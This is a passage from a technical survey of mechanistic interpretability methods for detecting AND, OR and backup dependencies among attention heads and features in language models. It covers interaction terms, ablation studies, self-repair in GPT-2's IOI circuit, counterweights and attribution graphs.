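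The 26 heads also differ slightly from those of Wang and colleagues. They include 5.6, 11.3 and 11.6, which the original circuit lacks, and omit three of its backup heads, 9.7, 10.2 and 11.9. The rerun is therefore weak evidence about how the backup heads interact.

### Models with both AND and OR terms

Writing a three-way OR as products takes seven terms, which makes a simple dependency hard to recognise. Another approach is to give OR its own kind of term.

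The product terms come from a formula called the Harsanyi dividend. For a set S, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, define the interaction as

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, |T| is the number of members in T, and v(T) is the score when only T is kept. For two components, this is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), the interaction term from the four-run test. Adding up the terms for all subsets of a coalition, along with the score when nothing is kept, gives that coalition's score exactly.

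Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, split the score into an AND part and an OR part, and calculate

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v_and(T)

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v_or(N∖T),

where N∖T means everything except T. The second formula is the first with kept and removed swapped, plus a change of sign. This works because an OR fails only when all its members are absent, so it is an AND of absences. In the combined model, an AND term counts when all its members are present, and an OR term counts when at least one is.

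With n variables there are 2ⁿ coalitions but about twice as many AND and OR terms, so the coalitions' scores alone can't determine how to split the effects between the two kinds of term. Lou and colleagues choose the split that minimizes the sum of the terms' absolute values. This works for pure cases. The sum for a three-way OR is 1 when it is written as an OR term and 7 when it is written as products, while a three-way AND gives 1 as a product and 7 as OR terms.

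A partial dependency can have more than one best description. For example, in the partial OR from the four-run test, the model scores 4 intact, 3.5 without A, 3 without B and 1 without either. All three descriptions below fit these scores exactly.

| Description | A | B | A and B | A or B | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products only | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| OR term, no AND term | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
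| OR and AND terms | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

The last two have the same total size and so receive the same penalty, although only one contains an AND. An AND or OR label from such a model may therefore reflect which solution the optimisation happened to reach.

Researchers have mostly applied these models to words in a prompt, not to components inside the network. Lou and colleagues give "piece of cake" as an example of an AND, because the phrase means "easy" only when all three words are present. Their example of an OR is "happy" and "excited", either of which makes a sentence positive. Ren and colleagues tested three language models and found that interactions among many words were usually close to zero. They also proved that, under certain conditions, only a few interactions can be large. One condition is that the average score rises as the model keeps more of its input. Attention heads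 may not meet this condition, since some lower the score.

Small changes to a prompt can also change the interactions. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AND and OR terms to analyze how 50 models answered multiple-choice questions. They made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their worked examples, 60% to 80% of the large interactions changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two, even when the model's answer stayed the same. If interactions between heads are equally sensitive, those measured on one template may not describe the task in general.

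### Random coalitions instead of a full list

Enumerating every coalition is feasible for ten heads but not for a hundred. Sampling random coalitions takes fewer runs because each run gives information about many sets of heads at once. If every head has an even chance of being kept, each of the eight kept-or-removed combinations of any three heads appears in about one eighth of the runs. With 5,000 runs, every triple has about 625 examples of each combination.

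Butler and colleagues use this idea in ProxySPEX, which has four steps:

1. Run the model on random coalitions of kept components and record its score.
2. Train a collection of decision trees to predict the score from the list of kept components.
3. Convert the trees exactly into a sum of interaction terms and keep the largest ones.
4. Search this simpler formula for the best set of components to keep.

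The method relies on interactions being hierarchical, which means that when three components interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. Butler and colleagues tested this on words and image patches and found that more than 80% of the relevant interactions among fewer components were also large. They did not test it on attention heads.

ProxySPEX measures interactions with parity terms, which depend on whether the number of kept components in a set is odd or even. In this form, a three-way AND and a three-way OR both have non-zero terms for every pair and single component, so both are hierarchical. A score that depends only on the parity of three components has only a third-order term. ProxySPEX's decision trees performed poorly in simulations with isolated five-way parity terms. The method should therefore suit AND and OR dependencies better than XOR-like ones.

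They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied three groups of three consecutive layers, with 96 heads in each group. They ran 5,000 random coalitions per group, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU, and scored each one by the model's accuracy on 120 questions. They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to remove and tested the smaller model on the remaining 111 questions.

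The main comparison was with the lasso, a linear regression that gives each head one additive effect and sets many of those effects to zero. The model pruned with ProxySPEX was more accurate than the one pruned with the lasso at every level of pruning tested and in all three groups of layers. It also beat the best of 5,000 random choices of heads. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the fitted variation in deeper layers.

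The pruning result is good evidence that accounting for interactions helps in choosing heads, although the test was small, with 111 questions. The interactions are harder to interpret. Measuring accuracy can make two additive heads appear to interact, as the earlier examples showed. The ablation method also creates interactions. After setting heads to zero, Butler and colleagues scaled up the layer's combined output to compensate, so removing one head changed the contribution of every other head in that layer. This could explain some of the same-layer interactions, but it doesn't obviously explain why they grow with depth. The study also reports interactions by layer and doesn't classify pairs of heads as ANDs or ORs.

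### When an additive model is enough

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, conclude that finding the heads that matter most to a task doesn't require modelling interactions. They also ablate random sets of heads, but fit only the additive lasso and treat interactions as noise. Compressed sensing recovers a few large values from a small number of combined measurements, so it suits this problem if only a few heads are important.

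On Llama-3.1-8B, 100 runs were enough to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 40.6 percentage points, while average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point. In a comparison with ProxySPEX, the additive method used 300 runs over all 1,024 heads and found five heads whose removal lowered maths accuracy by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX used 500 runs over the 96 heads of three layers and achieved a drop of 41.9 points.

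This comparison is weak evidence on whether heads interact. Removing two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, lowers accuracy by 35 points, so most of the task is finding those two, which both methods can do without accounting for interactions. Both heads are in the three layers that ProxySPEX searched. ProxySPEX had only 500 runs, a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues had used for a group of that size.

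A separate comparison gives some evidence that interactions do matter. Bair and colleagues chose five heads to remove in two ways. A greedy search finds the head whose removal does the most damage, removes it, and retests all the remaining heads before choosing the next. A single pass tests each head in the intact model and takes the top five. If effects were additive, both searches would choose the same heads. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses when each set of five is removed.

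| Task | Greedy (5,120 runs) | Single pass (1,024 runs) | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100 runs) |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200 runs) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200 runs) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100 runs) |

The greedy search did better on every task, with the largest gap, 27.6 points, on swearing. Some of the gap may be noise from choosing heads on small samples, but we would expect such a gap if some heads become important only after others are removed. Conditional ablation, covered in the next section, tests for such heads directly.

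Compressed sensing nearly matched the greedy search on swearing, despite its additive formula. One possible reason is that it measures each head while other heads are randomly ablated, rather than in the intact model. Suppose each head has probability p of being ablated. In a perfect OR pair, removing a head matters only when its partner is also gone, so its average effect is p times the full damage, whereas in the intact model it would be zero. For a perfect AND pair, the average effect is (1 − p) times the full damage. An additive regression on random ablations can therefore detect members of both kinds of pair, but it can't tell which heads are partners or which type of dependency they have.

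This advantage depends on p. If p is 0.05, a member of an OR has only a twentieth of its full effect, which may be too small to distinguish from noise. A researcher looking for ORs should therefore ablate a larger share of the heads, as long as the model still performs the task well enough to measure.

### Learning a set of heads directly

A third option is to optimise a whole set of heads at once. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* for a task that requires a model to detect changes to its own activations. They added a vector representing a concept at one of ten token positions, or made no change, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none".

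One study looked for 32 heads that control whether the model names a position at all. Each candidate head had an adjustable score, and each run patched only the 32 highest-scoring heads. Gradients then adjusted all the scores together. In the Llama model, the candidates were the 128 heads of four layers, which form about 10³⁰ possible sets of 32, too many to test one by one.

The team trained two masks per model to select heads for patching. The first selected heads whose outputs were copied from a run with the added vector into a run without it, to make the model name a position. The second selected heads for the reverse patch, to make the model answer "none". In all three models, the selected sets had larger effects on validation data than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. The two masks shared 18 heads in the Qwen and Gemma models and 16 in the Llama model, whereas two random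 sets would share about five in Qwen and eight in the others.

Chen and colleagues' rule for sorting connections can't be used to label heads that appear in only one mask as AND or OR, because these masks patch all 32 heads together. Restoring a complete set of AND partners has an effect, and so does removing a complete set of OR partners, so either direction can find both types. A head may also appear in only one mask because the two masks had different training objectives, or because the fixed size of 32 forced each mask to include or exclude borderline heads.

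The search can still miss an OR pair. If neither head is in the mask, adding just one has almost no effect, so the gradient is small and the search may select neither. Random starting scores help only if they happen to make the search select one of the pair early. Repeating the training with different starting scores would show which heads the search finds consistently.

A learned mask is most useful as a shortlist of heads to test further. A set of 32 heads has only 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, few enough to test directly. The search for a mask can also keep heads that matter only in combination, which ranking heads by their individual effects would miss.

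## Backup heads as OR partners

A researcher who already knows one side of an OR can look for the other side without searching through millions of sets. They need only ablate the known heads (the primary set) together and then test which of the remaining heads have become important. In GPT-2 small, ablating the name-movers in this way reveals their backups. Researchers call this compensation for the ablated heads self-repair.

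### How a backup differs from a symmetric OR

In a symmetric OR, both heads write the answer all the time, and either one would be enough. In a backup arrangement, only the primary head normally writes the answer, and the backup's output grows when the primary's output is missing.

The four-run test can't tell the two apart, because it looks only at the final score. A fifth run can. It removes the primary, A, while holding the backup, B, at the output it had in the intact model:

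| Structure | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A, hold B at its intact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric OR | no change | no change | behaviour lost | no change |
| Perfect backup | no change | no change | behaviour lost | behaviour lost |

B's ordinary output is sufficient for the behaviour in a symmetric OR, but not when B is a backup. Freezing a backup at its ordinary output prevents the response that would have preserved the behaviour. Denoising recovers the inputs of an ordinary OR gate, but it can also miss a backup because it restores the activation from the clean run, where the backup is idle.

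A head can respond only to heads in earlier layers. In the IOI circuit, the name-movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. Two of the eight documented backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are also in layer 9, so they receive no output from the name-movers. Removing the name-movers can still change these two heads' effect on the answer, but only because later parts of the model process their unchanged output differently.

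### The early findings

Wang and colleagues (2022) identified the IOI backup heads by removing the name-mover heads and measuring which other heads then contributed more to the answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported similar compensation between whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

They gave the model prompts that require a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The ablation effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. The ablation effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller.

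In the worked examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which partly made up for the loss. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which rules out the most obvious explanation for the compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards spare capacity.

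Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from layers to single heads and from one task to ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

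### Repair from normalisation alone

Some of this repair involves no other head. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the length of the vector. A head that helps to predict the right token usually writes in a direction that the rest of the stream already favours, so ablating it shortens the vector. The new scale S′ is smaller, and dividing by it enlarges everything that is left. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it except this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

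change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, two such heads each contribute 0.5, and ablating either one makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. Without one head, the logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 rather than 0.5. More than half of the head's effect seems to have been repaired, although no component responded.

Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. They attribute part of the rest to small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is ablated. The result also depends on which value replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it helped most, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

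Rescaling adds much less to the ablation excess than to apparent repair. If ablating both heads in the example gives a ratio of 1.04, the logit falls to 14 × 1.04 = 14.56. The joint effect is then 0.44 and the single effects sum to 0.42, so the pair is almost additive. A head whose ablation lowers the logit by less than its direct effect therefore does not necessarily have an OR partner.

### Conditional co-ablation

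Gong and colleagues turned the search for backups into a ranking of every head in the model:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set at once.
4. With the primaries still missing, ablate each candidate again and record the further change.
5. Rank the candidates by how much the size of the change grew between steps 2 and 4.

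The size of a change covers every token in the vocabulary, so the method doesn't need to know the right answer. If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gave that token, and v̄ is the average of the changes weighted by those probabilities, then

size = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²,

averaged over prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, and for small changes it is about twice the KL divergence. A head that matters equally with and without the primaries scores zero, however important it is.

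The method depends on step 4, and Gong and colleagues prove that some such step is necessary. In their example, the answer's strength is q + (1 − q)a, where q is 1 if the primaries are present and 0 if they are absent, and a is the backup's activation. A second head has the same activation but no connection to the output. When q is 1, ablating either head changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to each activation is zero. Any score built from a head's activation, gradient and single effect in the intact model is therefore the same for both heads. When q is 0, ablating the backup removes the whole answer, while ablating the other head still changes nothing. The formula expands to q + a − qa, which is the score of a perfect two-component OR.

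The second proof shows what the growth measures by splitting a joint effect into single effects and interactions. Ablating a candidate after the primaries adds exactly the terms that include the candidate. Subtracting the candidate's single effect leaves all its interactions with the primaries. With three primaries, these are three pairs, three triples and one set of four. With one primary, only the pair's ablation excess is left, so the method is equivalent to the four-run test with one side held fixed.

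The method measures only the total of these interactions, so they can cancel out, and the total doesn't show which primary the candidate backs up. The size is a sum of squares, so a head whose effect became more harmful would score as highly as one whose effect became more helpful. On the IOI circuit, the higher-order terms made little difference to the ranking. The method mainly saves computation, since it needs 283 runs for the 141 candidate heads, compared with 567 for testing every pair of a candidate and a primary.

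### Results on the IOI circuit

The table breaks down the large joint effect reported earlier for this circuit, where the intact logit difference is 2.57:

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group is close to additive within itself, and nearly all of the excess comes from losing both. But the two groups cost about the same when ablated alone, so these losses don't show which group is the backup. The difference appears in the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference:

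| Heads | Intact model | Name-movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

Gong and colleagues emphasise that the backups roughly triple their contribution when the name-movers are removed. But the combined contribution of the other 133 heads changes by slightly more than that of the backups, partly because the negative name-movers among them have less to suppress. The backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation in this circuit.

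Gong and colleagues tested the ranking by checking how highly it placed the eight documented backups. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect with the primaries ablated | 0.758 |
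| Growth, counting pair interactions only | 0.927 |
| Correlation with the primaries' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth of the best gradient score | 0.938 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, as a ratio | 0.984 |

Comparing the two states matters far more than how one measures the effect in each. The correlation score shows that the intact model contains information about backups. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores that measure one head at a time.

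The ranking has an AUC of 0.941 but is less accurate at the top, where a researcher would start. Its first eight heads include four of the eight documented backups, and its first twenty include six. Ranking by the ratio puts all eight backups in the first twenty. A plausible reason is that squaring favours heads that already had a sizeable effect, since the same growth raises the square more when the original effect is large. Dividing by the original effect removes that advantage but is unstable when the original effect is close to zero.

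The benchmark is partly circular because Wang and colleagues labelled the backups by their response to removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and copy names but contribute little to the answer. Three of the five are documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for the single effect in the intact model.

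### Checks on the ranking

The ranking of heads depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their loss does. Gong and colleagues tested whether any severe damage might make late heads matter more. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage to the task, overall change in the logits, and depth. With these as the primary set, the AUC for the documented backups averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The S-inhibition heads gave 0.69 and the induction heads 0.36.

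All eight backups are in the last three layers, but depth alone does not explain the result either. The AUC was still 0.909 when the candidates came only from those layers.

To control for normalisation, they recorded its scales in the intact run and reused them in the ablated runs, so that rescaling could not enlarge anything. The AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling had been adding noise to the ranking. It had not created the signal, because the backups kept 81% of their growth while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero.

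In the freezing test, the fifth run from the start of this section, the name-movers were ablated and the eight documented backups were held at their intact outputs. Holding the backups fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. It would have had no effect in a symmetric OR, so at least some of these heads respond to the ablation. Ablating the backups instead of freezing them lowered the logit difference by 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28). Roughly half of what they supply after the name-movers are ablated is therefore a response, and the rest is output they were already writing. The backups are a mixture of the two structures.

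Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest caused a loss of 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random sets of eight. Freezing the eight heads with the highest correlation scores caused a loss of 1.97, although that score was slightly worse at finding documented backups. A large loss therefore shows that a set of heads matters to the repaired behaviour, but not that the set consists of the backups.

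### Where the method is weak

The researcher has to supply the set of primary heads. Leaving some out does little harm, since one correct name-mover is enough for an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm. Adding one to the three name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. On a new task, where nobody knows the primary heads, errors in identifying them will carry over into the search for backup heads.

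The score is also a poor measure of how much each head repairs. Gong and colleagues measured repair by freezing one head at a time after removing the primaries. They tested four kinds of primary heads (name-mover, S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token) with three prompt templates each. The rank correlation between score and repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was highest for name-movers (0.204) and close to zero for duplicate-token heads (0.030). The method can produce a shortlist, but it does not reliably rank the heads by their share of the repair.

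A simpler score did better on completeness than conditional co-ablation. Gong and colleagues compared how far removing the name-movers lowers the logit difference in the circuit alone and in the full model. The gap between the two was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation to the circuit without backups reduced its gap to 0.24. Adding instead the eight heads with the largest effect after the removal, whether or not that effect had grown, reduced it to 0.18, although only one of those eight is a documented backup.

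The paper argues that the simpler score closes the gap with the wrong heads, because ablating the eight heads it selects along with the name-movers gives results far from those of ablating the documented backups. On individual prompts, the logit difference was off by an average of 1.71 for these heads and 0.99 for those selected by conditional co-ablation. Random sets of heads were off by only 1.24, so conditional co-ablation's match is also loose.

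The evidence from other models is also mixed. Gong and colleagues took the four strongest induction heads in each of eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, and used several scores to choose ten more heads to ablate. They then measured the damage to the model's ability to continue a repeated random sequence. The ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ten random ones in all eight models, averaging 6.7 times as much across model families, or 3.55 times without one extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B. Heads chosen by a gradient score from the intact model averaged 6.9 times as much. Ablating any important heads would do damage in this test, whether or not they are idle, so the result shows that the method can find important heads in other models but is weak evidence that those models have idle backups.

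### Counterweights instead of backups

Ablating a head can also lower the score by less than the head contributed because a later head was cancelling part of that contribution. Suppose a name-mover adds 4 to the score and a later head always subtracts half of whatever the name-mover writes, which leaves 2. Ablating the name-mover removes both the 4 and the −2, so the score falls by only 2. It looks as if a backup head replaced half of the name-mover's contribution, even though no head did.

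Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is what researchers have been seeing. They call such a component a counterweight, and their case rests on treating ablation as a matter of degree. For a pair of matched prompts with opposite answers, a component has one activation on each. Let m be the midpoint between the two and Δ the partner prompt's activation minus the presented prompt's. Replacing the activation with any value v is then a dose

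λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 is the unmodified model, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the partner prompt's activation.

Standard ablations can give almost any dose on this scale. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement would. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the original signal instead of removing it. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over IOI prompts, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9.

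Varying the dose can separate two kinds of component. One that switches on only after a failure should contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below some level, and then rise. A counterweight should respond in proportion from the start, following

contribution = baseline + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The proportion doesn't generalise, since the candidates were components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. Nor must the relation be exactly linear. A quadratic curve predicted the held-out doses better than the line did, although the curvature was small.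 Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

On the IOI circuit, they varied the dose on name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Negative name-mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times the next. Of the eight documented backups, four had small negative slopes (−0.018 to −0.127) and two were flat. The other two are in layer 9, the same layer as the name-movers, so the change could not affect them. Gong and colleagues chose one of the flat heads, 10.6, as their example of a backup because its direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21. The two experiments changed different name-movers in different ways and measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

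The first part of the objection is that the backups respond in proportion to the loss of the name-movers' output, rather than switching on at a threshold. Gong and colleagues' results support this. When they reduced the name-movers' output in steps of a quarter, the average size of the backups' output rose from 1.000 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150, in nearly equal steps with no threshold. An average over eight heads and many prompts could still hide individual thresholds, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that their work doesn't rule out components that activate only under ablation.

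The second part is that the components were already opposing the signal. This doesn't fit the IOI backups as a group. They contribute +0.57 in the intact model, and ablating them lowers the score by 0.30, whereas ablating a counterweight should raise it. Once the name-movers are removed, ablating the backups lowers the score by 1.02, so they are supplying the answer, not just opposing it less. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the name-movers contribute less, which is equally true of a backup that responds gradually. The counterweight account fits the negative name-movers much better, along with some of the other 133 heads that provide the second half of the compensation.

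### A community around the induction heads

One can also look for partners using the weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang of the IOI study) scores every pair of heads by how closely the directions one head writes to match the directions the other reads from. A clustering algorithm then groups the strongly connected heads of GPT-2 small into five communities. One community of 30 heads includes all five of the model's induction heads.

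The test used 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy from context predicts the second block far better than the first. Wang ablated heads by replacing each one's output with an average, then measured how much of that advantage each ablation removed.

| Heads ablated | Copying advantage destroyed |
|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% |
| Whole community of 30 | 94.7% |
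| Random sets of 30 from the same layers (median) | 1.9% |

Wang concludes that the other 25 heads, which do almost nothing individually, contain redundant mechanisms that tests of single heads miss. The community clearly matters, but these figures also fit other structures. If each of the 25 heads contributed 1.4 points, together they would account for the missing 34 points without any redundancy. Some of them could also feed the induction heads in an AND-like chain.

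Ablating the 25 without the five would distinguish between these possibilities. A loss of about 34% would indicate that the two groups' effects are additive. A much smaller loss would indicate an OR-like relationship, as expected of backups, and a much larger loss would indicate an AND-like one.

### A search that found no backup

Some circuits seem to have no backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with one like "storm". In GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, they used a gradient method to find sets of connections that reproduced at least 85% of the behaviour.

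They then deleted each circuit and ran the same search on what was left. If a compact backup existed, the search should have found a second circuit that worked. The best circuit it found had a faithfulness of only 0.0004 in GPT-2 small and less in the other three models. Deleting only the 20 most important connections led to nearly the same result, with the best remaining circuits reaching a faithfulness between 0.016 and 0.056.

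Punzo and colleagues note that a backup could still exist if it were spread over many connections or needed another dataset or objective to reveal it. The test is also strict because it requires a second route that shares none of the deleted connections. The IOI backups would probably fail it, because they rely on the same earlier heads as the name-movers to work out which name to copy. In the animacy circuits, the connection from the input to the first MLP layer is among the most important, so deleting the circuit would also disable any backup that needed that connection. A search closer to conditional co-ablation would remove only the late components that write the answer and leave the earlier ones in place.

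## AND and OR among features and neurons

An attention head can do several jobs, so a dependency between two heads may combine many smaller ones. Features and neurons are finer components, so a dependency between two of them is easier to match to a step in the computation. But there is much less evidence about features than about heads. Researchers have tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads and have frozen backup heads to see whether they respond to an ablation. Most studies of features either suppress them one at a time or remove a whole group at once, and neither experiment alone is enough to distinguish an AND from an OR.

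### How neurons and attention produce each dependency

A ReLU neuron computes an AND when neither input alone exceeds the neuron's threshold but the two together do, as in Chen and colleagues' toy transformer. With no threshold, the inputs are additive.

An OR needs something that stops responding once the first input has arrived, and a ReLU neuron has no upper limit. Other arrangements in a transformer do saturate:

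| Source of the OR | Both inputs | One input | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron that blocks the behaviour until A or B turns it off: 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax over two tokens, where A and B each add 5 to one token's attention score | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| Normalisation to length 1, where A and B each write 10 in one direction and the rest of the stream has length 1 at right angles | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0 |

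The first arrangement resembles a circuit that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Its "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known people and known answers suppress them. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the suppressing features on a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model named a sport instead of saying it didn't know. The suppression could be an OR, but when they inhibited only the "known answer" features on a question about Michael Jordan, the model sometimes sounded uncertain, so the remaining features apparently could not fully replace them.

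Attention scores are AND-like because they multiply query features by key features. The score between two positions is the dot product of a query vector from one and a key vector from the other. If a query feature has strength q and a matching key feature has strength k, they add wqk to the score, where w depends on the head's weights. Removing either feature removes the whole term. Two query features that match the same key feature add w(q₁ + q₂)k, so they are additive with each other, but each forms an AND with the key feature.

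Some functions need both AND and OR dependencies. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that one neuron cannot detect that two numbers sum to 5. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these use the same four inputs and the neuron only adds its inputs up. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. In Haiku, some features detect particular pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, and feed into features for "ends in 5".

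In logic, "ends in 5" is an OR of several ANDs. Ablation would not show the OR, however, because the alternatives serve different prompts and can't substitute for each other on any one of them. On 36 + 59, only the "6 + 9" features are active, so removing them causes all the damage. On a mixture of prompts, the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features would look additive, each accounting for its own share of the damage.

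### The four-run test on features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of feature contributions plus a reconstruction error, the part the features fail to capture. Each feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a fixed direction. To remove a feature, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the residual stream and runs the later layers on the result. The four runs are the same as for heads. The score can be the logit difference or the activation of a later feature. Using the later feature's activation lets the researcher test directly whether that feature needs both inputs.

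Many experiments instead clamp a feature to a negative value, which can create an AND. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(A + B) and both inputs are 1.

| Intervention | Intact | A changed | B changed | Both changed | Ablation excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The inputs are additive over the range of values they take in the intact model. Clamping either input to −1 also cancels the other, so one clamp alone switches the neuron off.

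### Anthropic's attribution graphs

The best-known examples of features working together come from Ameisen and colleagues. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that replaces a model's MLP neurons with more interpretable features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which an edge shows how much one active feature adds to another's input. To test the graphs, they clamped groups of features in the original model, usually to the negative of their normal values.

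On "36+59=", suppressing either the feature for a final 6 or the feature for a final 9 shut down the whole pathway that computes the last digit. The pathway that estimates the size of the sum stayed mostly intact. Instead of 95, the model answered 98 without the 6 feature and 91 without the 9 feature. An AND would produce this result, but so would two additive inputs clamped below zero. Setting each feature to zero would be a better test.

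Lindsey and colleagues studied the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals left the "Texas" features largely unchanged but made the model give an answer that was not a capital. The answer "Austin" evidently depends on both the "Dallas" features and the features that promote capitals.

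That does not require an AND inside the model. Suppose the Texas features add 2 to the logit of every Texan city, and the capital features add 2 to the logit of every capital. "Austin" gets 4, and no other word gets more than 2. Inhibiting either group leaves "Austin" tied with other words, even though the model only sums the two contributions. Distinguishing this sum from an AND would require more than the model's top answer, such as the logit of "Austin" with neither group inhibited, with each inhibited alone, and with both inhibited.

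The graphs can suggest an AND. A feature's incoming edges sum to its input, so if that input is 2 above the threshold, removing any one edge larger than 2 should switch the feature off. But this works only for dependencies in the graph, which omits two important kinds.

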